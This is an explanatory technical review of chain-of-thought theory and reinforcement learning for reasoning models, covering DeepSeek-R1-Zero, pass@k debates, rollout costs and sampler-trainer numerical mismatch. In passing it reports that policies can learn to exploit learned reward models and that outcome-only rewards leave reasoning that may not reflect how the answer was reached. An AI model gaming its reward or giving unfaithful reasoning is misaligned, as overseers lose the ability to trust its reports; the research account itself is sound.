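Only a sampled token goes from the top of the network back to the bottom. A choice among 50,000 vocabulary entries conveys less than 16 bits, while the hidden vectors hold thousands of numbers. Later positions can use both the token and the hidden vectors. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a measure based on this structure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation a model can perform between one readable intermediate result, such as a written token, and the next.

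Rearranging a row of letters shows why the extra steps help. Suppose a model is given the row ABCDE and a list of instructions. The instruction 2 1 3 4 5 puts the second letter first and the first letter second, which gives BACDE. Applying 1 3 2 4 5 to that row gives BCADE, and 2 3 4 5 1 then gives CADEB. If the model writes out each row, it needs only the latest row and the next instruction at every step, whereas to give the final row immediately it must combine the whole list within its layers.

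Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on this task with permutations of five items. Some models were trained only on the final answer. Others also received the intermediate results as training labels, but couldn't use them as input. A third group learned to write the intermediate results and build on them. The second group was a control for the possibility that a chain of thought helps only by supplying more labels. Only the third group solved the task well. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing one of five numbers. Li and colleagues designed the chains themselves and trained the models to reproduce them, so they didn't test whether reinforcement learning would have found them.

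### The theorems and their assumptions

Computer scientists use circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, to describe the limits of a fixed number of layers. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed depth, gates that can take a majority vote, and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside this class.

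Composing permutations of five items is among the hardest problems in the class NC¹, which allows somewhat deeper circuits than TC⁰. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as complexity theorists generally assume, no transformer of fixed depth and limited precision can solve this problem for lists of every length without writing intermediate tokens first. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the limits change with the number of tokens a model may write before answering.

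| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length n | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most those solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | At least everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including composing permutations of five items |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

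Li and colleagues proved the related result that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any circuit of T gates by writing T tokens. Each token records the output of one gate, and attention looks up the values that the next gate needs. They also explain why a very short chain adds little. There are at most n possible chains of log n binary tokens, so a circuit can check all of them in parallel.

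The content of the tokens matters too. In an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues discuss, a model prompted to write a row of dots before its answer did no better than when it answered directly. The dots took up as many positions as a chain of thought but recorded no intermediate results.

These theorems make strong assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal let numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the text's length. To prove what a chain of thought makes possible, they also assume an idealised attention that averages equally over the positions it selects, a mask that hides even the current position, and a modified normalisation step. Li and colleagues use a constant number of bits and round after every operation, but they allow a different set of weights for each input length. In both papers the model picks its next token deterministically. The proofs show that suitable weights exist,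 but not that any training method would find them.

The term "inherently serial" can also mislead when applied to lists of ordinary length. A network can combine permutations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,000 permutations take only ten rounds. A 60-layer model might have enough layers for that. The theorem applies because longer lists need more rounds, while the number of layers is fixed. For other problems, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit, nobody knows a comparable shortcut.

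The gain in sequential steps requires the model to feed each token back into the network as it writes, which all the autoregressive layouts do. It doesn't depend on a single stack or a causally masked prompt. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their construction also works for an encoder–decoder with an easy modification.

### Rewarding the result and leaving the reasoning free

Split a model's output into a chain of thought z and a final answer a. If the checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the average reward is

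$$J(\theta) = \sum_{z} \pi_\theta(z \mid x) \sum_{a\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z)$$

The first factor is the probability of writing a given chain, and the inner sum is the probability of answering correctly after it. Training can raise J by making helpful chains more likely or by making better use of the chains the model already writes. Nobody has to supply z, which helps because people who write out their reasoning often omit false starts and checks that a model might benefit from writing.

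Reinforcement learning needs no extra mechanism to train an autoregressive model's chain of thought. The chain and the answer form one sequence, so the policy gradient treats reasoning tokens exactly like answer tokens.

The checker ignores the reasoning z, so a correct answer earns the same reward after 50 tokens as after 5,000, even if the reasoning is repetitive, mixes languages or doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Training changes these features only as far as they affect the chance of a correct answer, unless developers reward them separately or limit length.

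### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek tested how far this method could go without any supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the resulting model, R1-Zero. Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model that has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek used a short template to request reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another, without advice on how to reason. The accuracy reward came from comparing the final answer with the known solution or running code against test cases, and the format reward came from checking the markers around the reasoning. DeepSeek updated the model with GRPO and avoided learned reward models because it had found that a policy may learn to exploit them in large-scale training.

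The most quoted measure is the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils with 30 problems. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per problem and averaged their accuracy. The base model scored 15.6%. After thousands of training steps, R1-Zero scored 71.0% according to the first version of the preprint, from January 2025. The Nature version and the revised preprint report 77.9%, a difference of about two problems. Both versions of the preprint report 95.9% on MATH-500, a broader set of mathematics problems. In the first version, taking the most common of 64 answers raised the AIME score from 71.0% to 86.7%, so the correct answer was often the most common one even when many individual samples were wrong.

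R1-Zero's average response grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens during training, although length was not part of the reward. The model also began to revisit earlier steps and try other approaches. In one example, an intermediate version stops partway through an algebra problem, produces the phrase "aha moment" and starts again. DeepSeek says these behaviours arose spontaneously.

"Spontaneously" needs some qualification. R1-Zero had no supervised fine-tuning, but its base model had already learned to imitate people, and probably other models, working through problems. The supplement to the Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), acknowledges that the base model's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, along with many examples of written-out reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers generated by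 OpenAI's models.

The growth in length fits the theory about sequential steps but doesn't confirm it, because a longer answer also leaves room to check a result or retry after a mistake, which can help even when no single line of reasoning is very deep. The choice of algorithm may also affect length. According to the Nature supplement, PPO adds its KL penalty at every token, so the total penalty builds up over a long answer and may discourage length. GRPO puts the penalty directly in the loss, and DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference model with the latest policy, so the policy could move further from where it began. Some implementations of GRPO also divide by answer length, which could needlessly lengthen wrong answers, but DeepSeek's published formula doesn't include this division.

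The same supplement has a result on credit assignment. On a set of mathematics problems, with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when λ had its usual value of 0.95. PPO nearly matched GRPO when λ was raised to 1, which lets the final reward reach every token at full strength. DeepSeek's explanation, which is plausible, is that value models struggle here because later steps in a long chain of thought may revise or contradict earlier ones, so a partial answer is a poor guide to the final reward. For this kind of text, one crude reward for the whole trajectory may work better than a bad estimate of each token's contribution.

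R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. According to the supplement, the mixing may have arisen because the base model was trained mostly on Chinese and English. The reward did not discourage it, since an answer in two languages could be just as correct. DeepSeek therefore alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users. The table shows AIME accuracy in the revised preprint and the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

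| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| R1-Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on a few thousand readable chains of thought | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| R1-Dev2 | Dev1 plus reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| R1-Dev3 | Further fine-tuning on reasoning and general tasks | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Dev3 plus reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 79.8 | 87.6 |

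The model trained only to copy readable reasoning scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME, a gap DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then recovered 15 of those points. Most of the improvement in the judge's preference came from the other stages, especially the last, which also rewarded answers to general prompts.

### Starting from answers the model can already find

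DeepSeek's base model solved about one AIME problem in six on an average attempt. Some success of this kind is essential, because a GRPO group in which every answer is wrong has only zero advantages. (With a format reward the group may still teach the model where to put its markers, but not how to solve the problem.)

For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 independent samples is

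$$1 - (1 - p)^{16}$$

With p = 10%, this is 1 − 0.185, or about 81%. With p = 1%, it is 1 − 0.851, or about 15%, so the model would need to sample nearly seven groups on average to get one with a correct answer.

When only one of 16 sampled answers is correct, training reinforces it strongly. The mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the correct answer has an advantage of +3.87 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.26. This helps rare solutions become more common, provided that the model samples them.

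Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this limit. DeepSeek compared it with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller base model from another company. Fine-tuning the model on answers written by R1 worked better than training it directly with reinforcement learning. Copying a stronger model in this way is called distillation. DeepSeek concluded that pretrained models already have substantial potential for reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power can bring it out.

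### New abilities or a narrower choice of old ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. They gave models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct.

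Training can raise a model's accuracy at k = 1 and lower it at large k. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, for an average of 96%. The trained model averages 50% because it never solves B.

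Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and in Llama-3.1-8B. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them on all the mathematics benchmarks as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the problems that a trained model solved were nearly a subset of those the base model solved. Tests on code and on mathematics with images gave similar results, though the starting models in those tests had already been instruction-tuned.

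Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 hard problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were five of six (leaving out one ambiguous case) and four of six. These samples are small, but they make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole pattern. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation for the coding results, because a random program almost never passes all its unit tests.

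They also checked whether a base model would be likely to write the trained model's solutions. The base model gave these solutions probabilities typical of its own more probable answers. The test covered only two AIME problems, too few to support a claim about every reasoning path.

The gap persisted under several changes to training and sampling. Six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO, gave similar results. Raising the number of samples per prompt from 8 to 32 helped slightly. Making the trained model's sampling more random, to match the base model's variety, recovered only part of the loss. Distillation raised the whole pass@k curve, perhaps because the stronger model's solutions contained something new to the student.

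Yue and colleagues' strongest claim, that the base model sets an upper bound, goes further than their evidence. They tested particular training runs on fairly small models and leave open whether much longer training could overtake the base model. The bound is also imprecise because, as they acknowledge, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct proof given enough attempts. "Already in the base model" therefore has to mean within some limited number of samples.

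Later work supports the finding that outputs become less varied. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model's solutions vary less on problems from its reinforcement learning than on unseen ones, enough for an outsider to detect which problems were in the training set. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the lost coverage to problems that the base model rarely solves. Training can settle on a wrong approach to such a problem before the right one has been sampled. This is plausible because a group of samples that all fail gives the correct approach no support, while updates from other problems keep changing the same weights. Some developers of new algorithms now assume that this narrowing occurs. *AGPO* (2026), for instance, is designed to make correct answers more frequent without losing the base model's coverage.

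But a model can learn to solve new problems during training and still solve fewer in total, because it can lose the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. A noticeable fraction became solvable during training, including on a held-out benchmark, while the model stopped solving a growing number of other problems. Restricting updates to problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed upper bound.

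However, the base model may still be able to solve a problem that it failed in all 256 attempts. If it solves a problem 0.2% of the time, it has about a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in a second set of 256. Some of the apparent gains could come from such problems. The improvement in total coverage is better evidence because it doesn't depend on selecting problems that the base model failed.

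The two sides may also partly disagree about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution is the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a problem needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it succeeds on only 0.08% of attempts, and 256 samples will usually contain no correct solution. If training on easier problems raises the rate per step to 95%, the success rate rises to 36%. The model can then solve a problem that was practically out of reach, even though no individual step is new.

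This also explains how training can get past all-zero groups. Easier problems provide the first rewards, and the skills they strengthen may let some samples succeed on harder problems. This can continue as long as the harder problems need only more reliable versions of familiar steps, but greater reliability won't help if they need an idea that the model never samples.

There is still little evidence from inside the models. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training improves behaviour by changing the final distribution over outputs, while leaving the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. This fits the view that training concentrates existing abilities, but it covers only one kind of representation in one kind of task. A model could keep the same representations of arithmetic errors and still learn to combine its steps into solutions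 it almost never completed before.

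## The cost of sampling and the mismatch between sampler and trainer

Long chains of thought slow training, because a decoder can score a finished answer in one pass but has to write it token by token. Developers usually generate the answers with one program and train the model on them with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Over thousands of tokens, these small differences can add up and ruin a training run.

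### How much time goes on sampling

For every new token, the GPU must load the model's weights and the stored results for earlier tokens from memory. According to *SortedRL* (2026), this memory traffic is the main limit on generation speed. One load of the weights can serve many answers, so engineers have the model generate answers in large batches. A single answer still takes a long time. In *Taming the Long-Tail*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured 165 tokens per second for a single answer from a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. At that rate, 16,000 tokens take 97 seconds.

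In reported measurements, rollouts take from about half to over nine tenths of training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier figures of roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90%. Its own test gave 49% on ordinary production requests and 58% on a version with long chains of thought. *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65% across four algorithms with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports 58% to 71% with a 7-billion-parameter model. These figures aren't directly comparable because the models, tasks and hardware differ, but rollouts take the largest share of training time in all of them.

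Hu and colleagues cite a ByteDance run in which training a 32-billion-parameter model for 385 steps took 11 days on 128 GPUs. If rollouts take 85% of each step, doubling their speed shortens the step by 42.5%, while doubling the speed of everything else shortens it by only 7.5%.

Samples from the same prompt can easily share its stored intermediate results, so a group of 16 answers needs only one pass over the prompt. This saves little computation when each answer is far longer than the prompt.

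### Waiting for the longest answers

Synchronous training can't start an update until every answer in the batch is finished. Most answers are fairly short, but a few run up to the length limit. *EfficientRollout* describes one rollout in which half the answers were finished after 13 seconds and 99% after 30, but the whole batch took 88 seconds. The system spent about two thirds of that time waiting for the last 1% of answers, with most of the hardware's capacity unused.

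Better scheduling can save some of this time. *TAILROLL* (2026) reports that scheduling designed around the longest answers cut rollout time by 34% and total training step time by 22% when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens.

Speculative decoding speeds up sampling. A small draft model writes the next few tokens, and the large model scores them all in a single pass, as it would score a finished answer. The software keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects. For example, if the draft model gives "gut" a probability of 0.5 and the large model gives it 0.25, the software keeps a drafted "gut" half the time, so "gut" comes through with a probability of 0.25. When the software rejects a token, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave less probability than the large model did. The output then has exactly the large model's distribution, so the policy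 gradient needs no correction.

Reinforcement learning makes speculative decoding harder because the large model keeps changing, so the draft model's guesses get worse. Hu and colleagues retrain their draft model, which has a single transformer layer, on GPUs that are idle because they have finished writing their answers. Speculation helps most when few answers remain. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it made writing up to 3.6 times faster for one answer and up to 2.5 times faster for 32 at once. The system therefore switches it on only when the number of unfinished answers falls below a threshold, 32 by default.

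In a test with 128 answers, the whole rollout ran 2.44 times faster. If rollouts take 85% of a step, the step should run about twice as fast. Hu and colleagues measured speed-ups of 1.7 to 2.1 times over verl, a widely used training library, and rewards rose along nearly the same curve as without speculation. The gain depends on scale, and was only 1.21 times with a 7-billion-parameter model on a single eight-GPU server. They averaged speeds over just three steps and started with a draft model they had already trained, so a complete run might gain somewhat less.

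### Training on old samples

Another remedy is to update the weights without waiting for every answer to finish. With partial rollouts, the software pauses the longest answers, updates the weights, and then finishes those answers with the new policy. Asynchronous training separates sampling from training completely, with some GPUs generating answers continuously while others update the weights.

In both cases, some training samples come from older weights. Gholipour and colleagues measure this staleness as a lag, the number of updates between the policy version that generated a batch and the version trained on it. A single answer can also contain tokens from several versions. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how AReaL, an asynchronous system, interrupts generation when new weights arrive. AReaL discards the stored intermediate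 results computed with the old weights, recomputes them for the text so far, and then continues.

Importance ratios can reweight old samples, but ordinary PPO clipping works badly with such samples. Suppose the weights that generated an answer gave "gut" a probability of 0.25, a recent version gives it 0.30 and the current one 0.33. The ratio of current to original is 1.32, above the usual limit of 1.2, so PPO would stop raising the token's probability even if the answer was good and the latest change was small. Decoupled PPO, which AReaL uses, splits the ratio in two. It multiplies the token's term by 0.30/0.25 = 1.2 to correct for the sample's age, and clips only the recent change, 0.33/0.30 = 1.1, which is within the limit.

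No fixed number of updates makes samples too old to learn from well, because the damage depends on how far each update moves the policy. Even synchronous training uses slightly old samples when it takes several steps per batch. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters using either one or eight updates per batch. With eight, the last update uses samples that are seven updates old. Once they had fixed a separate problem with mismatched experts (described below), both versions ran for 180 rounds without collapsing. The best average score on four mathematics benchmarks was 71.8 with one update and 68.1 with eight. Some of this gap may come from the learning rate, which also differed.

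Larger lags need more protection. AReaL caps the lag by slowing the intake of new prompts. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that a fixed clipping range becomes less reliable as samples age, and narrows the range for stale tokens. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes the time spent writing an answer from the time the answer waits in a queue. A simple age limit would mostly discard long answers, since they take the longest to write. The method therefore counts waiting time in full but adjusts the penalty for writing time by how much the policy has drifted. In mathematics experiments, this gave better results than unfiltered asynchronous training and kept most of its time savings.

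### Two programs with the same weights

Samples can come from the wrong distribution even without any lag. Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang generate text quickly, while separate training software such as FSDP or Megatron computes the gradients. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) loaded the same weights into vLLM and FSDP and found tokens that vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP gave 0, though such cases are rare. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) also reports differences as large as 1.0 on extreme tokens, although the average difference in a batch is small.

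Most of the disagreement starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of an addition can depend on the order of its terms. In floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. GPU programs order their additions to suit the batch size. The sampler writes one token at a time, while the trainer scores thousands in parallel. This difference makes rollouts slow, and it also contributes to the mismatch because the two are likely to add terms in different orders.

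Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that even a single inference engine can give different outputs for the same prompt. The company gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and always took the most probable token, which should give the same text every time. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

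Sampling settings can add a further error. Some samplers drop the least probable tokens and rescale the rest. If the remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.9, a token at 0.45 is sampled with a probability of 0.5. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the sampler then has to report the rescaled probability, or the trainer will correct for the wrong distribution.

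### How small errors accumulate

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so errors in them add up too. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.01, their sum over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. The sampler and trainer then typically disagree about the probability of the whole answer by a factor of about 2.7. A constant bias is far worse because the errors don't cancel. A bias of 0.001 per token adds up to 10 over the same answer, a factor of about 22,000.

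Some bias is unavoidable because the sampler assigns the tokens it picks a higher log-probability, on average, than the trainer does. The average gap is the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is zero only if they are identical. Ma and colleagues measured it on answers averaging nearly 10,000 tokens and found 0.00064 per token for an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model and 0.0015 for the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Over 10,000 tokens, these gaps add up to 6.4 and about 15, which correspond to probability ratios of roughly 600 and over 3 million. A few extreme tokens probably contribute much of the total, so many answers will show a smaller gap.

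Write μ for the sampler's policy and π for the trainer's. The policy gradient assumes that the samples come from π, so the software has to reweight them:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[ \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x) \right]$$

The gradient is biased if it isn't multiplied by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the sampler and as low as 0.01 in the trainer, and traces many training collapses to a few such tokens or even one. The push on a sampled token is proportional to 1 minus its probability, so the push on such a token is 0.99 using the trainer's probability, but at most 0.6 using the sampler's. Multiplying by 0.01/0.4 reduces the 0.99 to about 0.025. *LongCat-Next* instead filtered out data with large mismatches, which prevented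 the problem.

### Importance corrections and their limits

Yao and colleagues proposed correcting each token separately with truncated importance sampling, which multiplies a token's term by π/μ but caps this ratio. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that this stabilises training even when the sampler uses heavily rounded weights to save time. But the correction is incomplete, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, because a token's ratio corrects the choice of that token given the earlier text but doesn't correct for the earlier text also having come from the sampler.

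The ratio for the whole answer corrects both but is extremely noisy. Its average is 1, yet for long answers most ratios can be close to zero while a few are very large. Developers therefore cap the large ratios or discard the answers that have them.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, compared these methods on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should eventually reach nearly 100% on such problems, so failure is easy to recognise. They trained in two software frameworks, verl and Oat, using BF16, the standard 16-bit number format.

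Without a correction, GRPO peaked at 73% in verl and 84% in Oat and then collapsed. Token-level correction raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but training still collapsed. Discarding answers whose sequence-level ratio was too high kept training stable, though the model learned slowly and reached at most 95%. Both corrections needed an extra pass through the model, which Qi and colleagues estimate adds about 25% to the computation for training. Neither removes the mismatch between sampler and trainer, so developers still optimise the model for the trainer's arithmetic and then deploy it on an inference engine.

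### More precise or identical arithmetic

Qi and colleagues then switched both programs to FP16, an older 16-bit format that uses ten bits for the digits of a number, while BF16 uses seven. The next number after 1 is therefore about 1.001 in FP16 and 1.008 in BF16. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. Accuracy on the training problems reached 99%, and the AIME 2024 score was 39%, compared with 34% for the stable BF16 method. The differences between algorithms also nearly disappeared, which suggests that the mismatch had caused much of the trouble.

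BF16 became standard because it covers a much wider range than FP16, whose largest number is about 66,000. Values in very large models may exceed that limit. Qi and colleagues expect engineers to solve this, but they tested models of at most 14 billion parameters, or 30 billion with a mixture of experts. They also tried a 32-bit sampler with a BF16 trainer. Training was fully stable, but sampling took nearly three times as long, which is a serious drawback when rollouts already take most of the time.

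Thinking Machines Lab removed the mismatch by rewriting the low-level GPU routines, called kernels, to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and by changing the trainer to match the sampler bit for bit. In a test on mathematics problems, training without a correction collapsed after a spike in the mismatch around step 318. Training continued smoothly with importance weights, and also with identical arithmetic, which kept the KL divergence between the sampler and the trainer at exactly zero. This is good evidence that the mismatch caused the collapse, though it comes from a single comparison. The new kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts instead of 26.

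### One ratio for the whole answer

Researchers at Alibaba approached the instability through the ratio between the old and the new policy. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that token ratios add noise because each one rests on a single sampled token. Their method, GSPO, instead uses the length-independent ratio mentioned earlier, the geometric mean of an answer's token ratios:

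$$s(\theta) = \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/T}$$

It clips this number to a narrow range, from 0.9997 to 1.0004 in its experiments. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, the probability of the whole answer can still rise about 55-fold or fall to a twentieth before clipping takes effect.

A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained stably with GSPO and learned faster than with GRPO for the same amount of computation. Alibaba then used GSPO for its latest Qwen3 models. It isn't entirely clear why GSPO works better, but part of the benefit may come from leaving out more bad updates, since the share of tokens it clipped was about a hundred times that of GRPO.

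Zheng and colleagues also suggest that GSPO could use the sampler's probabilities directly, because small errors have little effect on an average over the whole answer. Averaging does shrink random errors, so a standard deviation of 0.01 per token falls to 0.0001 over 10,000 tokens, but it doesn't remove a bias. With the KL divergence of 0.0015 that Ma and colleagues measured on the same type of model, a typical ratio would start at about 0.9985, which is below the lower clipping limit. Most failed answers would then contribute nothing to the update. Developers would have to adjust the clipping range before using the sampler's probabilities this way.

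### Replaying the choice of experts

Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to rounding. Each of their layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them and activates only the highest-scoring few for each token. If two experts score nearly the same, a rounding error can change which one the model uses, which may change the output considerably. Ma and colleagues found that about 10% of router decisions differed between the sampler and the trainer, and 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer.

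Their method, rollout routing replay, records which experts the sampler used and makes the trainer use the same ones. The trainer still computes how much weight each expert gets, so the router can keep learning. Replay reduced the KL divergence from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the value for the ordinary model. The table shows the best average score each run reached at any point on the four mathematics benchmarks. The runs lasted up to 180 rounds.

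| Starting model and updates per batch | Method | Best average | Round of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, one | GRPO | 62.2 | 60 |
| Fine-tuned, one | GRPO with token-level correction | 66.2 | 105 |
| Fine-tuned, one | GRPO with replay | 71.8 | None |
| Base, one | GRPO | 61.7 | 105 |
| Base, one | GRPO with token-level correction | 69.2 | None |
| Base, one | GRPO with replay | 70.7 | None |
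| Fine-tuned, eight | GRPO | 48.8 | 120 |
| Fine-tuned, eight | GSPO | 66.8 | None |
| Fine-tuned, eight | GRPO with replay | 68.1 | None |
| Fine-tuned, eight | GSPO with replay | 69.0 | None |

Replay prevented collapse in every setting, while token-level correction did so in only one of two. Adding token-level correction to replay lowered the best scores slightly, perhaps because little mismatch remained to correct.

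The mismatch also grew during the runs that failed. In the run that collapsed at round 60, over 10% of tokens eventually had probabilities that differed between the two programs by more than a factor of two. With replay, the share stayed below 0.01%. Qi and colleagues saw a similar rise before their own collapses. By contrast, *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* treats the numerical part of the mismatch as roughly constant during training. One possible explanation for the growth is a feedback loop, in which faulty updates make the model write more text on which the programs disagree. Qi and colleagues suspect a bias in the optimisation but haven't confirmed it. Developers can use a growing mismatch as an early warning of collapse.

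Replay slowed Ma and colleagues' training by about 3%, but the slowdown depends on the software. *Relax* (2026) reports an overhead of 32% in verl and 1.9% in its own system, which transfers the recorded choices alongside other work. Rewards in that experiment followed the same path with and without replay, so this kind of mismatch doesn't always ruin a run.

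## Reinforcement learning on encoder–decoder models

Policy-gradient training requires a model that generates one token at a time and can score a finished answer quickly. Decoder-only and encoder–decoder models both do this, so reinforcement learning should work about equally well on them if no other difference matters. Published experiments mostly support this for short outputs. Long chains of thought and long conversations are harder to judge, partly because hardly anyone has tried them with encoder–decoders.

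### Exact log-probabilities from two stacks

To score "Das ist gut" as a translation of "That is good.", the software runs the encoder once over the English sentence and the decoder once over all three German tokens in parallel:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta\big(y_t \mid \mathrm{Enc}_\theta(x),\ y_{<t}\big)$$

Here Enc(x) is the encoder's output. The sum is exact, as it is for a decoder-only model. Importance ratios, clipping, group advantages and the KL penalty use only these log-probabilities and the rewards, so they carry over unchanged.

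The gradient also reaches the encoder. A reward for "gut" changes the decoder's weights and, through cross-attention, the weights that encoded "good". Answers to the same prompt can share one pass through the encoder, just as they can share the prompt's stored results in a decoder-only model.

A value model can also use an encoder without a causal mask, because the encoder processes only the prompt, which comes before every sampled token. In the answer, the decoder's causal mask prevents each value estimate from depending on later tokens.

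### Programs, summaries and translations

*CodeRL* (Le, Wang et al., 2022) applied REINFORCE to CodeT5, an encoder–decoder for program code with 770 million parameters. The encoder received a programming problem of up to 600 tokens, and the decoder wrote a program of up to 512. The reward was 1 if the program passed all its unit tests, −0.3 if it failed any, −0.6 if it crashed and −1 if it didn't compile.

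The baseline was the reward of the program that the model wrote when it always chose the most probable token. If that program doesn't compile (reward −1) and a sampled one compiles but fails a test (reward −0.3), the sampled program has an advantage of −0.3 − (−1) = +0.7, so training makes it more probable even though it is wrong. A smaller model that predicted test outcomes gave different weights to the tokens within each program. With a single program per problem, the full method solved 2.20% of test problems, compared with 1.36% without the baseline and 1.62% without the token weights.

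Le and colleagues ran the same training on GPT-Neo, a decoder-only model with 2.7 billion parameters. They had already fine-tuned both models on correct programs. The table shows the percentage of 5,000 test problems that each model solved with one program after different kinds of further training.

| Further training | GPT-Neo (decoder-only) | CodeT5 (encoder–decoder) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 | 2.00 |
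| Fine-tuning only | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1.18 | 1.64 |
| Both | 1.44 | 2.20 |

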